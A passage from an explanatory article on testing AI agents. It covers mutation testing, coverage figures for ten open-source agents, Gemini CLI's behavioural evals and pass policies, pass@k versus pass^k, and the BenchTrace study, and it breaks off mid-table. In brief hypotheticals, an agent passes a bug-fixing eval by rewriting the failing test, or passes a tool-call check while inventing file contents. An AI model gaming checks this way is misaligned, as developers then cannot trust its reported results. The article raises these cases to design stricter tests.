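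A fixed response can also leave code untested without the developer noticing. Lumivate built its agent on Pydantic AI, a framework that provides two stand-ins for the model. Pydantic's official guide, *Testing*, demonstrates the simpler one on a weather agent whose tool fetches historical data for past dates and a forecast for future ones. The stand-in calls every tool automatically but with placeholder values, so whatever the user wrote, the tool looks up the weather on 1 January 2024 at a location called "a". Because that date is in the past, the test passes without running the code that fetches forecasts. The guide points this out and switches to the second stand-in, a function written by the developer, which takes the date from the user's message.

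The risk grows as developers replace more of the agent with stand-ins. Kohl and colleagues warn that a test that replaces every component gives no real insight into how the components work together. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) measured this on six recorded incidents. In one, an agent issued a refund and took the amount from the order's identifier. The fix capped refunds inside the tool.

Chawla and Koul first replayed each incident with every response held fixed, including the tool's. The tool's code never ran, so the replay returned the same excessive refund with or without the cap, and the test failed both the faulty and the repaired code. They then held only the model's first response fixed and let the tool run on the recorded request. This version failed the faulty code and passed the repaired code in all six incidents.

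They then made 192 small changes to the repaired tools, such as altering a comparison or a constant. The tests with everything fixed detected none, and the tests that ran the tool detected 51. Of the remaining 141, 110 had no effect on the recorded request, so no test based on these recordings could have detected them. The other 31 altered details that the tests were designed not to check, such as a status label, and the tool still blocked the harmful action.

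Chawla and Koul built these small, three-step incidents themselves with a simulated model, so the detection rate is weak evidence about larger agents. The zero applies more generally, because no test can detect a fault in code it doesn't run. ADK's replay plugin can also return recorded tool results, and a replay that does so would miss a fault inside the refund tool.

A stand-in for the model also has to return realistic responses. Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, examined ten open-source agents and found that the tests of all ten replace the model, but that this alone didn't make the deeper parts of the harness easy to reach. A response passes through several components, each of which requires particular fields, a particular state and a set order of events. If the response lacks a field, the harness may reject it before it reaches the code the developer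 wanted to test.

Kimi Code, a programming agent from the Chinese company Moonshot, has shared helper functions that build valid responses for different situations, such as a tool call or the end of a turn, so a developer can change one detail and rely on the helpers for the rest. It also has local servers that imitate the connection to the model's provider. OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, has plenty of stand-ins too, but its developers organise them less systematically and often have to rebuild the setup for each new test. Xiong and colleagues think this difference helps explain why Kimi Code's tests reach much more of the code that handles the model's output.

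Shared helpers still have to be updated when a provider changes the format of its responses. Otherwise, the tests will keep passing with the old format while the real agent fails to read the new one.

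## Ten open-source agents: how much of their code the tests exercise

Xiong and colleagues ran the developers' own tests for ten agents and measured how much of the code the tests executed and how many deliberately inserted faults they detected. They chose popular open-source agents whose test suites they could run. Six of the agents write, repair or review code. The others do research, operate a web browser, run data experiments or act as general assistants. The smallest, SWE-agent, has about 13,000 lines of code, and the largest, OpenClaw, has about 851,000.

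### Code that depends on the model's output

Much of a harness, such as the code that reads settings, opens connections and creates sessions, does the same thing whatever the model returns. Xiong and colleagues focus on the rest, which they define as every harness statement that uses a value derived from a model's response, or whose execution depends on such a value. The value may be derived through any number of steps.

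Their example is a short function that runs one turn of an agent with a search tool:

1. It creates a session if none exists.
2. It sends the conversation to the model.
3. For each tool call in the response, it looks up the requested tool by name, converts the arguments from text into data and runs the tool.
4. It returns the model's message and the tool results, then closes the session if it created one.

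The code that processes the tool calls and returns the results depends on the model's output, while the code that opens and closes the session does not. Only the search tool is registered, so if the model requests a tool called "find", the lookup raises an error that the function does not catch. Badly formatted arguments also raise an uncaught error. A test in which the model's stand-in always requests a valid search would run every line of the loop without triggering either error.

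Bugs of this type reach users. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 3,037 bug reports from four projects, including OpenAI's programming agent Codex, and identifies 255 bugs that appear only when the harness mishandles a particular model response. Of these, 71 crashed the session and 108 gave a wrong result with no error or warning. In one case, after Codex had edited several files, its harness shortened the long conversation to a summary that left out the edits. Codex then made a new plan, as if it had just started. A test that checked only that the summarising code produced a summary would have passed.

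### Lines, branches and mutants

Line coverage is the share of executable lines that the tests run. Branch coverage is the share of outcomes at decision points, such as the true and false outcomes of an "if", that the tests exercise. Neither measure depends on what the tests check. Mutation testing measures whether the tests detect small deliberate changes to the code, like those Chawla and Koul made to their repaired tools. Each altered version is a mutant, and the mutation score is the share of mutants that make at least one test fail.

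Suppose the refund agent's harness checks the amount that the model requests against what the customer paid:

```python
def check(amount, paid):
    if amount > paid: return "refuse"
    return "refund"
```

A test that requests £30 on a £34 order and expects "refund" runs all three lines, so line coverage is 100%. The test takes only one of the two branches, so branch coverage is 50%. A second test that requests £340 and expects "refuse" brings branch coverage to 100%.

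If a programmer types `>=` instead of `>`, both tests still pass, but the shop will refuse anyone who is owed the full price, including the customer with the cracked kettle. Only a test that requests exactly £34 detects this mutant. Some mutants behave the same as the original code, so even a thorough test suite may score below 100%.

### Coverage in the ten agents

On average, the tests ran 44.27% of the lines and 41.18% of the branches in model-dependent code, and detected 33.60% of the mutants there. The results varied widely.

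| Agent | Lines, model-dependent code | Branches, model-dependent code | Mutation score, model-dependent code | Lines, whole project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Code | 93% | 83% | 71% | 72% |
| Roo Code | 68% | 62% | 61% | 57% |
| OpenClaw | 57% | 51% | 53% | 60% |
| OpenHands | 55% | 53% | 42% | 67% |
| Aider | 54% | 49% | 35% | 59% |
| Browser Use | 28% | 25% | 25% | 38% |
| SWE-agent | 45% | 44% | 24% | 59% |
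| PR-Agent | 27% | 26% | 17% | 38% |
| GPT Researcher | 11% | 11% | 4% | 26% |
| RD-Agent | 5% | 7% | 4% | 21% |

About 38% of the mutants were in code that no test ran. Another 26% were in code that the tests ran, but the tests didn't detect them. The tests therefore detected only a little more than half of the mutants they reached.

Xiong and colleagues' figures don't show that developers neglect model-dependent code more than other code, although they conclude that it gets too little attention. Model-dependent code has lower average line coverage than the whole project (44% against 49%) but higher average branch coverage (41% against 37%). Most of these agents have thin tests throughout. A better reason to concentrate on model-dependent code is that it contains 32% of the branches in only 22% of the lines.

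### The decisions that tests miss

Xiong and colleagues randomly sampled 700 branch conditions in model-dependent code. The tests exercised every outcome for 26% of these conditions, only some outcomes for 25%, and none for the remaining half.

Permission checks had the best coverage, with tests exercising all outcomes for 15 of 30. Code that handles the model's tool requests came next, at 63 of 165. Coverage was much lower for code that coordinates the agent's steps (14 of 98), processes what the tools return (16 of 87) or recovers from errors (9 of 51).

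The weak areas matter for reflection. A refund agent, for example, can correct a failed payment only if the harness passes the error back to the model and lets it try again. If that code is faulty, the agent may repeat its mistake even if the model reasons well.

Xiong and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how easily a developer can work out the right input. A tool declares its arguments, so the developer can see what a valid request looks like and how to vary it. A permission check is often a single function that a test can replace with one that always allows or always refuses. But error recovery depends on what happened earlier in the run. To test how the harness reacts to a third failed card refund, a developer has to construct three requests, three matching errors and whatever the harness would have stored by then.

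All these pieces must also fit together. Xiong and colleagues call the rules for how they do so "agent-harness contracts." One rule is that every tool result must match the call that produced it. Chen and colleagues describe a bug in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, in which the numbers of calls and results no longer matched. The model provider rejected the request, and every later message in the conversation failed with the same error.

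A test can fail on correct code if the test violates the code's contract. For example, one automatically generated test omitted a required command from a tool call, then expected the harness to handle the omission in a way its developers had never promised.

### Generating tests that respect the contracts

HarnessTester, a tool by Xiong and colleagues, finds model-dependent code that the existing tests don't run, prompts a language model to write a test that reaches it, and repeats the process as coverage grows. Other test generators work similarly, but HarnessTester also helps with contracts in two ways.

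One is a set of instructions in the prompt. The model is told to give fake responses the same structure as real ones, build any history the target code needs, and put each stand-in where the harness actually uses the real component. It is also told to test different behaviours instead of writing more variants of one already tested.

The other is a lookup tool. If the code under test needs an `Action` object that another file defines, the model can call the tool with the file and the name `Action`. Ordinary code then finds and returns the definition, which shows the fields an `Action` must have.

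With two hours per agent, HarnessTester raised line coverage of model-dependent code by an average of 26 percentage points, which would bring the average from 44% to about 70%. This gain was 76% larger than that of the best rival tool for each agent. Without the help on contracts, HarnessTester gained about half as much. OpenClaw's mutation score barely rose, as the new tests detected 185 more of its 46,967 mutants.

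Xiong and colleagues then collected 250 bugs that the agents' developers had fixed and that no test had exposed at the time. They gave each tool the faulty function or class but not the fix or a description of the bug. A tool got credit if its test failed on the old code and passed on the repaired code and a person confirmed that the test had exposed the same bug.

| Tool | Bugs found, of 250 | False positives | Cost per bug found |
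|---|---|---|---|
| HarnessTester | 43 | 7 | $1.80 |
| HarnessTester without help on contracts | 15 | 5 | $4.33 |
| Best rival tools | 2 | 0 | $10.84 |

The best rival tools achieved more than half of HarnessTester's gain in coverage but found less than a twentieth as many bugs. Extra coverage is therefore a poor predictor of how many real bugs a new set of tests will find. HarnessTester still missed 207 of the 250 bugs, even though it had information about where to look. All the tools used GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, so a stronger model might find more.

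A trial on recent versions of the agents was closer to ordinary use, because nobody knew in advance where the bugs were. Xiong and colleagues generated tests for 100 functions in each codebase, inspected every failure by hand and identified 122 bugs, 88 of them previously unknown. Eleven of those 88 were in Roo Code, whose closed repository no longer accepted reports. Developers have confirmed 69 of the other 77. Xiong and colleagues do not say how many failures were false alarms, which a team would need to know to estimate the work of checking failures.

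One of the new bugs leaked passwords and other secrets from Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser. The agent is supposed to mask secrets before it saves a history of its actions. Its masking function handled text and dictionaries inside a list, but left a list inside another list unchanged. The generated test put a fake credential in a nested list, built a valid action and history around it, saved the history and found the credential in the file. The developers have since fixed the function.

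Full coverage would not have exposed this bug. A test whose input is a list containing some text, a dictionary and a number exercises every path through the faulty function and still passes. Mutation testing has a similar weakness, because it alters existing code and the fault here was a missing case.

### Where developers' tests concentrate

Surveys of a wider range of projects show which parts of their agents developers test. For *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025) collected nearly 127,000 test functions from 39 frameworks and 439 applications built on them, and classified a sample of 759 functions by the component under test.

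About 30% of the sampled tests in frameworks and 39% in applications tested tools and similar resources, such as parsers and databases. In both groups, about 5% mainly tested the model and about 1% mainly tested prompts, the text instructions sent to the model. In older machine-learning applications, 24–30% of the testing effort went to the model.

Hasan and colleagues consider it rational to focus tests on code with predictable results, but call the lack of prompt tests a critical blind spot. Their method probably understates how much developers test the model, because it counts Python functions whose names begin with `test_`. A function that runs an evalset of 200 scenarios counts once, and an evalset run by other means may not count at all.

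Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, counted projects instead of test functions. Of 157 open-source agents, 87.3% had conventional tests, and 49.7% had evaluations, benchmarks or similar material. The two surveys are compatible, because a project can have some evaluations while nearly all its test functions check ordinary code. Only eight projects, or 5.1%, had tests for prompt injection (planted text that tries to redirect the agent) or other adversarial input, and the study did not record whether those tests worked.

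*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) reports a similar result from another survey, *Tangent*, which Pan led. Only about 7–8% of tests in open-source agent projects target qualities such as security, speed, privacy or resilience. Most of those tests concern security, so developers seldom test what happens when a tool times out or a service is unavailable.

### What full coverage leaves out

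In the search-agent example, one line of code calls the model, and a test covers that line by running it, whether the model chooses well or badly. The prompt may be several pages long, but a coverage tool treats it as data. With scripted responses, the shop's developers could cover every line and branch of the refund agent's harness and detect every mutant, but the real model could still omit the delivery charge.

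An agent's behaviour can change while its test coverage stays the same. In an invented example from Hasan and colleagues, a home agent turns on the lights when a user remarks that it is too dark to read. The provider then updates the model without notice, and the agent sometimes asks whether the user would like the reading lamp on instead. The harness hasn't changed, so tests that replace the model with a stand-in still pass and cover the same lines. To detect the change, the developers would have to give the real model the same sentence several times and check whether it calls the light tool.

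Low coverage is still useful to know about, because tests can't detect a fault in a line they never run. To measure how well tests cover the model's choices, Huo and colleagues want to count patterns of tool use, sequences of steps and states of memory, but they report that no widely accepted standard exists. Developers mostly use their own judgement to decide which unusual cases to include.

Kahani and Bagherzadeh's coverage formula partly addresses this by counting the tools and handovers that a system declares. But it marks a tool as covered after one successful use, even if the model calls it at the wrong moment in every other situation. Counting code or tools can't measure scenario coverage, which is how well the tests represent those situations.

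## Gemini CLI: testing single decisions of a model that varies

Red Hat's *Behavioral testing for AI agents* (2026) points out that an agent can pass every test that uses a scripted model and still call the wrong tool, request a tool that doesn't exist, put personal data in a tool's arguments or get stuck in a loop. Google writes behavioural evals to find faults like these in Gemini CLI, its command-line programming agent. Each eval runs the real model on a short task and checks an observable action, usually a tool call.

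Google has since moved most users to a successor, Antigravity CLI. Google announced in *An important update transitioning Gemini CLI to Antigravity CLI* (2026) that Gemini CLI would stop serving free users and individual subscribers on 18 June 2026. Organisations with enterprise licences and customers with paid API keys kept access. Google developed Gemini CLI in public, so anyone can read its tests and the developers' reasons for changing them.

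### One test from start to finish

The invented test below follows the format in Google's *Behavioral Evaluations & EDK Guide*, slightly simplified.

```ts
evalTest('USUALLY_PASSES', {
  suiteName: 'file-reading',
  suiteType: 'behavioral',
  name: 'reads several notes in one call',
  files: {
    'notes/monday.md': 'Call the supplier.',
    'notes/tuesday.md': 'Order new boxes.',
    'notes/friday.md': 'Count the stock.',
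  },
  prompt: 'Summarise each file in the notes folder in one line.',
  assert: async (rig) => {
    expect(await rig.waitForToolCall('read_many_files')).toBe(true);
  },
});
```

The test software creates a folder with the three notes, starts Gemini CLI there and sends the prompt to the real model. The agent then works as it would for a user, and the software logs every tool call. The final assertion checks the log for `read_many_files`, a tool that reads several files at once. An agent that opens the notes one by one fails the test, because Google wants it to batch such requests.

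The test covers one decision. It ignores the summary because the wording changes from run to run, so an agent that reads all three notes in one call and then invents their contents will pass. The developer needs another test for the summary's accuracy.

In an example from Mullen and Gunderman, a user asks about the weather in Mountain View, California. The test fails any agent that doesn't call the web search tool, even one that describes the weather correctly.

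Mullen and Gunderman advise against writing such tests on the first day. They suggest that developers rely on instinct until the agent is good enough to help with its own code, and then use evals mainly to check that a new prompt, tool definition or model hasn't made the agent worse.

### Rules for new tests

A program called a validator checks each test file without running the model. If it finds an error, it blocks the change that contains the test. Its main rules prevent tests that could pass or fail for the wrong reason:

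- Every test must check for at least one tool call. A test that only checked that the agent had not deleted a file would also pass if the agent did nothing.
- Every tool named in an assertion must exist. If a developer misspelled the name of a forbidden tool, the check could never fail.
- A test that involves reading or editing files must create those files first.
- Every test must have a prompt and one of three pass policies.

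The validator can't check whether a task is realistic. *Add some dos and don'ts to behavioral evals README* (gundermanc, 2026) added advice on this to the project's documentation. (gundermanc is Christian Gunderman, who co-wrote the article with Mullen.) It recommends that developers write a few realistic tests rather than many artificial ones, use unambiguous assertions, and check that a new test fails before they improve the prompt. A test that already passes can't show that the improvement worked.

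Some of the project's own tests were unrealistic in another way. Eleven tests of the agent's memory gave it either the `save_memory` tool alone or that tool and three others, so it had few or no other tools to choose by mistake. In March 2026, *fix(evals): remove tool restrictions and add compile-time guards* (SandyTao520, 2026) gave the agent its full set of tools in these tests and six others. The change also makes any future test that restricts the tools fail to compile. The memory tests still passed in all 18 automated runs, three on each of six models.

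### Pass policies and promotion

The three policies describe how often developers expect a test to pass. `ALWAYS_PASSES` is for behaviour expected on every run, and `USUALLY_PASSES` is for behaviour the model shows most of the time. `USUALLY_FAILS` is for behaviour the agent rarely gets right, so that developers can notice when it improves.

Google tells developers to start every new test at `USUALLY_PASSES` and run it at least three times on their own computer. The project then runs the evals every night on several models. Developers can promote a test to `ALWAYS_PASSES` once its nightly results are stable, though Google sets no minimum number of nights.

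Three local runs are enough to find a broken test but not an unreliable one. A test with a true pass rate of 80% has a 51% chance (0.8³) of passing three independent runs. Nightly data is much better at exposing such a test, because the test has only about a 0.1% chance of passing 30 runs in a row. A test with a true pass rate of 95% would still have a 21% chance of passing all 30.

Developers need high standards for promotion because small failure rates add up. If 100 independent tests each pass 99% of the time, all of them pass in only about 37% of runs (0.99¹⁰⁰). For all 100 to pass in 95% of runs, each would have to pass about 99.95% of the time. Real tests aren't fully independent, since an overloaded model server can make many fail at once. When failures cluster like this, more runs pass completely than the calculation predicts, but 37% still gives a fair idea of the problem.

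### Flaky tests and downgrades

A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. In February 2026, Gemini CLI's developers downgraded two groups of flaky tests from `ALWAYS_PASSES` to `USUALLY_PASSES`.

The first downgrade affected a test of how the agent, when checking its own changes, handles errors that were already in the project. NTaylorMullen (2026) proposed the downgrade in *chore(evals): update validation_fidelity_pre_existing_errors to USUALLY_PASSES*, a pull request (a code change that other developers can review before it is accepted), and explained that the behaviour varied and involved complex tool use. The downgrade was meant to stop the test from cluttering the results of the project's automatic checks while still tracking it as a measure of quality.

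Two days later, *test(evals): mark all save_memory evals as USUALLY_PASSES due to unreliability* (jerop, 2026) downgraded every memory test. The tests were delaying a change to the agent's planning process, and the downgrade was merged 26 minutes after jerop opened it.

Both downgrades may have been right, but neither pull request gives a pass rate. A test that passes 97% of the time now has the same label as one that passes 60% of the time, and would keep that label if its pass rate fell to 60%. In a comment on a later change, Gunderman confirmed that the automatic checks on pull requests run only the `ALWAYS_PASSES` tests. The checks therefore skip the downgraded tests, and a change that broke the agent's memory could get through.

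By late March, the memory tests seemed much more stable. In addition to the 18 automated runs, SandyTao520 ran all 11 tests three times locally, and all 33 runs passed. If each test had a true pass rate of 80%, that would happen less than once in a thousand attempts. The improvement could have come from the model, the prompt or the tests themselves. The project could have considered promoting the tests again based on these results.

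Sometimes an eval fails because of a bug in the test. ishaan-arora-1 (2026) found that one Gemini CLI eval read the log of tool calls without waiting for it to be complete. An agent could make the right call and still fail because the software hadn't recorded it yet. Lowering the test's pass policy would hide this bug, which a developer can fix by adding a wait.

### A proposed test of self-correction

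Gemini CLI had no behavioural eval for error recovery when the contributor ayazhankadessova proposed one in March 2026. The pull request, *feat(evals): add behavioral eval for error recovery and self-correction*, contained two tasks intended to cover the full loop of noticing a bug, diagnosing it, fixing it and checking the fix.

In one task, a small program passes text to a function that takes numbers. The prompt is to fix the type error and verify that the program compiles. To pass, the agent must edit a file, remove the error, and run the compiler.

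In the other task, a function uses `>=` where it should use `>`, so one of the program's tests fails. The agent must run the tests, fix the function and leave the test file unchanged. Without that last condition, an agent could pass by rewriting the failing test to accept the wrong answer.

These tasks cover less of the loop than the title suggests. The prompt for the second task tells the agent that the tests are failing, so the agent doesn't have to notice the problem. The agent also didn't write the bug, so finding it isn't reflection. As described in the pull request, the checks for this task require the agent to run the tests, but not necessarily after its edit. An agent could pass by running them once, seeing the failure and fixing the function, without running them again. A stricter test would check the log for a successful test run after the last edit.

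An automated reviewer found another weakness. The test checked which file the agent had edited by searching the whole text of the tool call for `src/utils.ts`, so an agent that edited a different file but mentioned that name in the new text would have passed.

Google did not adopt the proposal. A bot closed the pull request on 5 April 2026 under a general rule that outside contributions may be closed after 14 days if they lack a "help wanted" label. Only automated accounts had commented, so the closure isn't evidence of what the maintainers thought of the test. No later version is known.

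### At least one pass, or all of them

Developers who run a test several times can summarise the results in two ways that look alike and mean very different things. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k trials passes. The second, pass^k, is the chance that all k trials pass. If each trial passes independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

An agent that passes 75% of trials has a pass@3 of 1 − 0.25³, or 98%, and a pass^3 of 0.75³, or 42%.

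| Pass rate per trial | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 13% |
| 75% | 98% | 42% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 73% |
| 99% | over 99.99% | 97% |

Pass@k is useful when someone can pick out the successful attempt. A programmer can ask a coding agent for three versions of a function, run the tests on each and keep one that works. Chromium, the open-source browser project, added support for pass@k to its prompt tests, which run on Gemini CLI. A shop can't refund the same customer three times and keep the best result, so its developers need to know how often the agent succeeds on every attempt. The τ-bench result for eight trials of each retail task measured this, as pass^8.

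*Eval Suite*, the documentation of another project's agent tests, also uses pass^k. One lucky run can't inflate this metric, which is why the documentation calls it noise-free, but the result can still change from one batch to the next with no change in the agent. For example, a task with a true pass rate of 75% will pass all three trials in only 42% of batches. The project labels a task flaky if it passes some of its trials but not all. It treats a few flaky tasks as normal, and a previously stable task that becomes flaky as a warning.

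The difference between the two measures also matters when a program repairs the agent's prompt. Mullen and Gunderman describe a loop in which a model keeps editing its own system prompt until a failing test passes, while the rest of the suite checks for new faults. If the loop stops at the first pass, it in effect selects for pass@k. If none of the edits helps but the test passes half the time anyway, the loop will still report success within three attempts 88% of the time. Requiring several passes in a row before accepting an edit would make such false successes less likely.

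### Blocking one change or watching the trend

Mullen and Gunderman prefer measuring pass rates over batches of runs to blocking changes on single runs, and a simple calculation supports them. Suppose a test passes 95% of the time, and a bad change lowers this to 80%. If one failed run blocks a change, the test will block the bad change only 20% of the time and will also block 5% of harmless changes. Over 100 runs, the test would pass about 95 times without the bad change and 80 times with it. Chance typically moves these totals by only two to four passes, so the difference would be clear.

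The batch shows a fault only after it is already in the product, and if developers merged ten changes that day, they have to work out which one caused it. In March 2026, *feat(evals): add overall pass rate row to eval nightly summary table* (gundermanc, 2026) put a single pass rate at the top of Gemini CLI's nightly results to make regressions easier to spot. Developers still need the rows for individual tests, because an average can hide a fault in one place, as the overall score did for the ordering agent.

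Google's own practice was more mixed than its advice. On 2 March 2026, failing evals blocked changes to Gemini CLI. Gunderman lifted the block, then found and fixed a real regression. The evals became compulsory again, but gundermanc (2026), in *ci(evals): only run evals in CI if prompts or tools changed*, restricted them to changes to prompts, tools or the evals themselves, to limit disruption from future failures. In this case, the block worked as intended, because it made someone investigate a fault that might have shown in a trend line for days before anyone acted.

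The narrower rule misses some faults, because code elsewhere in the harness can change what the model sees and a provider can update the model without a pull request. The nightly runs have to catch those faults. In April, *Alisa/approve button* (alisa-alisa, 2026) added a requirement that a maintainer approve each run in a separate set of evals on pull requests, because these runs are expensive and give outsiders' code access to Google's API key.

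Before a release, Google also compares the new version's eval results with the average of earlier runs, according to its *Release confidence strategy*. This should catch a sudden drop. If recent releases count towards the average, a slow decline could get through, because each slightly worse version would lower the average for the next.

Anthropic's *Continuous evals in CI*, by contrast, lets one failure block a change. In its invented example, a coding agent writes code that logs a customer's name and phone number after someone edits the agent's instructions. One of five checks fails, the change can't be merged, and the developer restores the missing instruction. Blocking is easier to justify here than for an inefficient way of reading files, because the harm is serious and ordinary code can detect it exactly. The developer should still rerun the eval several times with and without the instruction,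 since one failure doesn't prove that the edit caused it.

A sensible compromise is to block on behaviour that is both important and very reliable, and to track the rest in batches. Gemini CLI's policies allow this, as long as developers promote tests that become stable and investigate tests before downgrading them.

### Stopping when the evidence is sufficient

Batches can be expensive. Bhardwaj estimates that 50 scenarios with 100 trials each would cost $25,000–75,000 per check, assuming $5–15 per complex run. Short tests are far cheaper. The 7,605 trials in Bhardwaj's own experiments cost $227, or about 3 cents each.

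Bhardwaj's software, AgentAssay, bases its result on a confidence interval. If developers require a pass rate of 85% and the agent passes 45 of 50 trials, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 96%. The true rate could be above or below 85%, so the result is inconclusive. With 180 passes in 200 trials, the lower end of the interval just reaches 85%, so the agent passes.

Sequential testing can reduce the number of trials by checking the evidence after each one. AgentAssay uses a method that the statistician Abraham Wald developed, called the sequential probability ratio test. Suppose that a good agent passes 90% of trials and a bad one passes 80%. The developers accept a 5% risk of failing the good agent and a 10% risk of passing the bad one. The test then works as follows:

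1. Start with a ratio of 1. The ratio compares how well the bad agent's pass rate explains the results with how well the good agent's does.
2. After a pass, multiply the ratio by 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. After a failure, multiply it by 0.2/0.1, or 2.
3. If the ratio falls to 0.10/0.95, or about 0.105, stop and pass the agent.
4. If the ratio rises to 0.90/0.05, or 18, stop and fail the agent.
5. Otherwise, run another trial.

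Twenty passes in a row are enough to pass the agent, and five failures in a row to fail it. One failure cancels out about six passes. The developers can check the results after every trial without raising the error rates, because the method's limits allow for repeated checks. Rerunning an ordinary test until it passes does raise the error rate.

In Bhardwaj's worked example with these settings, a fixed-length test needs about 109 trials. Bhardwaj reports that the sequential test needs an average of 52 if the agent is good and 34 if it is bad. The 34 appears to be a mistake, because Bhardwaj's formula gives about 54 trials in both cases. The sequential test therefore saves about half the trials.

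Bhardwaj reports a larger saving of 78% in experiments with five models and three scenarios. Savings of that size are plausible when an agent's pass rate is far above or below the required rate. For example, the test of an agent that never fails ends after 20 trials instead of 109. An agent with a true pass rate of 85%, halfway between the good and bad rates, would need nearly 80 trials on average, and an unlucky run could take more than 109. Developers who can't run that many trials need to set a maximum and accept an inconclusive result when they reach it.

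The method also assumes that trials are independent and that the agent's true pass rate stays the same throughout. If the provider updates the model halfway through, the second assumption fails. The example tests one agent against a fixed standard. Comparing a new version with an old one to detect a fall from 90% to 80% requires about 215 trials of each, according to Bhardwaj's formula for a fixed-length test.

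Running many scenarios raises the same problem as the 100 tests. If each of 50 scenarios has a 5% chance of failing a good agent, at least one will fail it 92% of the time. AgentAssay applies a standard correction that requires stronger evidence when there are more scenarios. With 50, the clearest failure counts only if it would arise by chance at most 0.1% of the time, instead of 5%. Meeting this threshold takes more trials, which reduces the saving.

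AgentAssay can also run some checks at no cost by analysing transcripts developers have already recorded. This works for questions about past runs, such as which tools the agent used. Like ADK's replay tests, it can't show how the agent will behave with a new prompt or model.

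## BenchTrace: testing whether an agent understands its past failures

Gemini CLI's behavioural evals check what an agent does within one run, but some agents also store lessons from finished runs. If such an agent repeats a mistake, its task score doesn't show whether it misunderstood the first failure, forgot the lesson or ignored it. *BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses two tests to separate these possibilities. In the first, a model has to explain a stored run that failed. In the second, an agent that has seen such a run gets a chance to repeat the failure. Neither test checks whether an agent corrects itself during a run.

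### Three questions about each failed run

BenchTrace contains 1,821 stored runs. More than three quarters come from simulated worlds: text adventure games, household chores, navigation on a grid and science experiments. The rest come from web shopping and group travel planning.

In one run, the agent goes back and forth between a yard and an office without making progress. Huang and colleagues call this type of failure a loop. They discarded other runs that looped between the same two places, to get as many different failures as possible. Two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled each remaining run independently, and a person resolved differences between their labels for the failures that mattered most.

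The model under test reads the whole run and answers three questions:

1. Does the agent's performance have room for improvement? For the loop, the answer is yes.
2. Which steps should the agent have handled differently? The model can name up to three ranges. If the loop lasted from step 20 to step 29, that range is the correct answer.
3. What went wrong in those steps? The model picks a type from a list, here "loop", and describes the mistake in one sentence.

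Before the third question, the model receives the correct steps, whatever it answered to the second. Otherwise, a model that wrongly chose steps 60–65, in which the agent examined a harmless desk, would miss the loop in its explanation, even if it could recognise the loop when shown the right steps. With the correct steps supplied, a wrong explanation shows a problem with diagnosis alone.

This doesn't show how often a model would reach the right explanation unaided, so Huang and colleagues also count the runs in which a model passes all three questions in sequence.

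### What the models understood

Huang and colleagues tested the open-weight model Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Both were released in 2025 and are much less capable than the best models of late 2026.

| Measure | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed that something went wrong | 94.9% | 94.1% |
| Overlap between the named steps and the correct ones (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Named the correct type of failure | 45.1% | 55.8% |
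| Described the cause, graded by a model (0 to 1) | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Passed all three questions | Under 30% | Under 30% |

The results in the first row are much less impressive than they look. Every stored run contains a failure, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 100%. The prompt also includes the agent's final score and the maximum possible score, so a model can often answer without reading the run. Accuracy fell to 60% and 66% on travel planning, where the failures were subtler. A better test would hide the score and include successful runs.

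Huang and colleagues grade the second question by dividing the number of steps that the correct range and the model's range share by the number of steps in at least one of them. If the loop covers steps 20–29 and the model names steps 22–31, the ranges share 8 of 12 steps, so the overlap is 0.67, which passes the 0.6 threshold for the combined result. Naming steps 25–34 would give 5 of 15, or 0.33, and fail.

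The low scores for the type of failure are partly due to unclear categories. Huang and colleagues used Cohen's kappa to measure how well the two labelling models agreed on types. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, and it ranged from 0.23 on grid navigation to 0.64 on web shopping. The sentence describing the cause is probably a fairer test, and both models did better on it.

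Huang and colleagues also graded those sentences by word overlap, using the same kind of formula as ADK's default check. The two models' overlap scores were nearly equal, at 0.34 and 0.33, but the model used as a grader rated GPT-4.1 much higher.

### A second chance to make the mistake

The second test uses complete agents, most of which keep some kind of memory. To test the lesson from the yard-and-office loop, Huang and colleagues would proceed as follows:

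1. Give the agent the stored run with the loop, so that it can update its memory.
2. Give it a number of unrelated runs. These contain other failures but no loops, so the agent can't learn about loops from them.
3. Take another run in which an agent got into a loop, and cut it off just before the loop began.
4. Let the agent continue from there, and check whether it gets into the same loop.

Cutting off the run guarantees that the agent faces the situation in which the failure can occur. An agent that started from the beginning might never reach that situation, and would then appear to have learned something even if it hadn't.

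The failure avoidance rate is the share of these test cases in which the agent avoids the target failure. Huang and colleagues vary two things. The first is distance, the number of runs the agent sees before the test. At distances of 1, 5 and 10, the agent sees the relevant run followed by zero, four and nine unrelated runs.

The second is how similar the original failure is to the one in the test. In the easiest cases, both come from the same run, so the agent only has to remember it. In the next group, they come from different runs of the same subtask, such as two attempts at one adventure game. In the hardest cases, they come from different subtasks, such as two games, so the agent needs a lesson that holds in both.

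A program decides whether the agent avoided the failure by comparing the agent's observations after the cut with the original agent's observations during the failure. For a mistake in a single step, one matching observation counts as a repeat. A loop counts as repeated if at least half of the original observations recur within a stretch of the same length. An agent that leaves the yard and office but then gets stuck between two other rooms therefore counts as having avoided the failure.

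To check the program, Huang and colleagues had a person and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge 180 cases. The two agreed on 132, and the program matched their verdict on 81.8% of those, with a kappa of 0.538 (only moderate agreement). The 48 excluded cases were probably harder, so the program's true error rate may be higher. The program was less accurate on failures that unfold over many steps, such as loops (74.2%), than on single-step mistakes (88.6%).

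### Avoidance with and without memory

An agent can avoid a past failure by luck, so Huang and colleagues also tested an agent with no memory of earlier runs. The table shows its avoidance rate with Qwen3-32B, alongside the rates for Reflexion and the best of six memory methods for each task.

| Task | No memory | Reflexion | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
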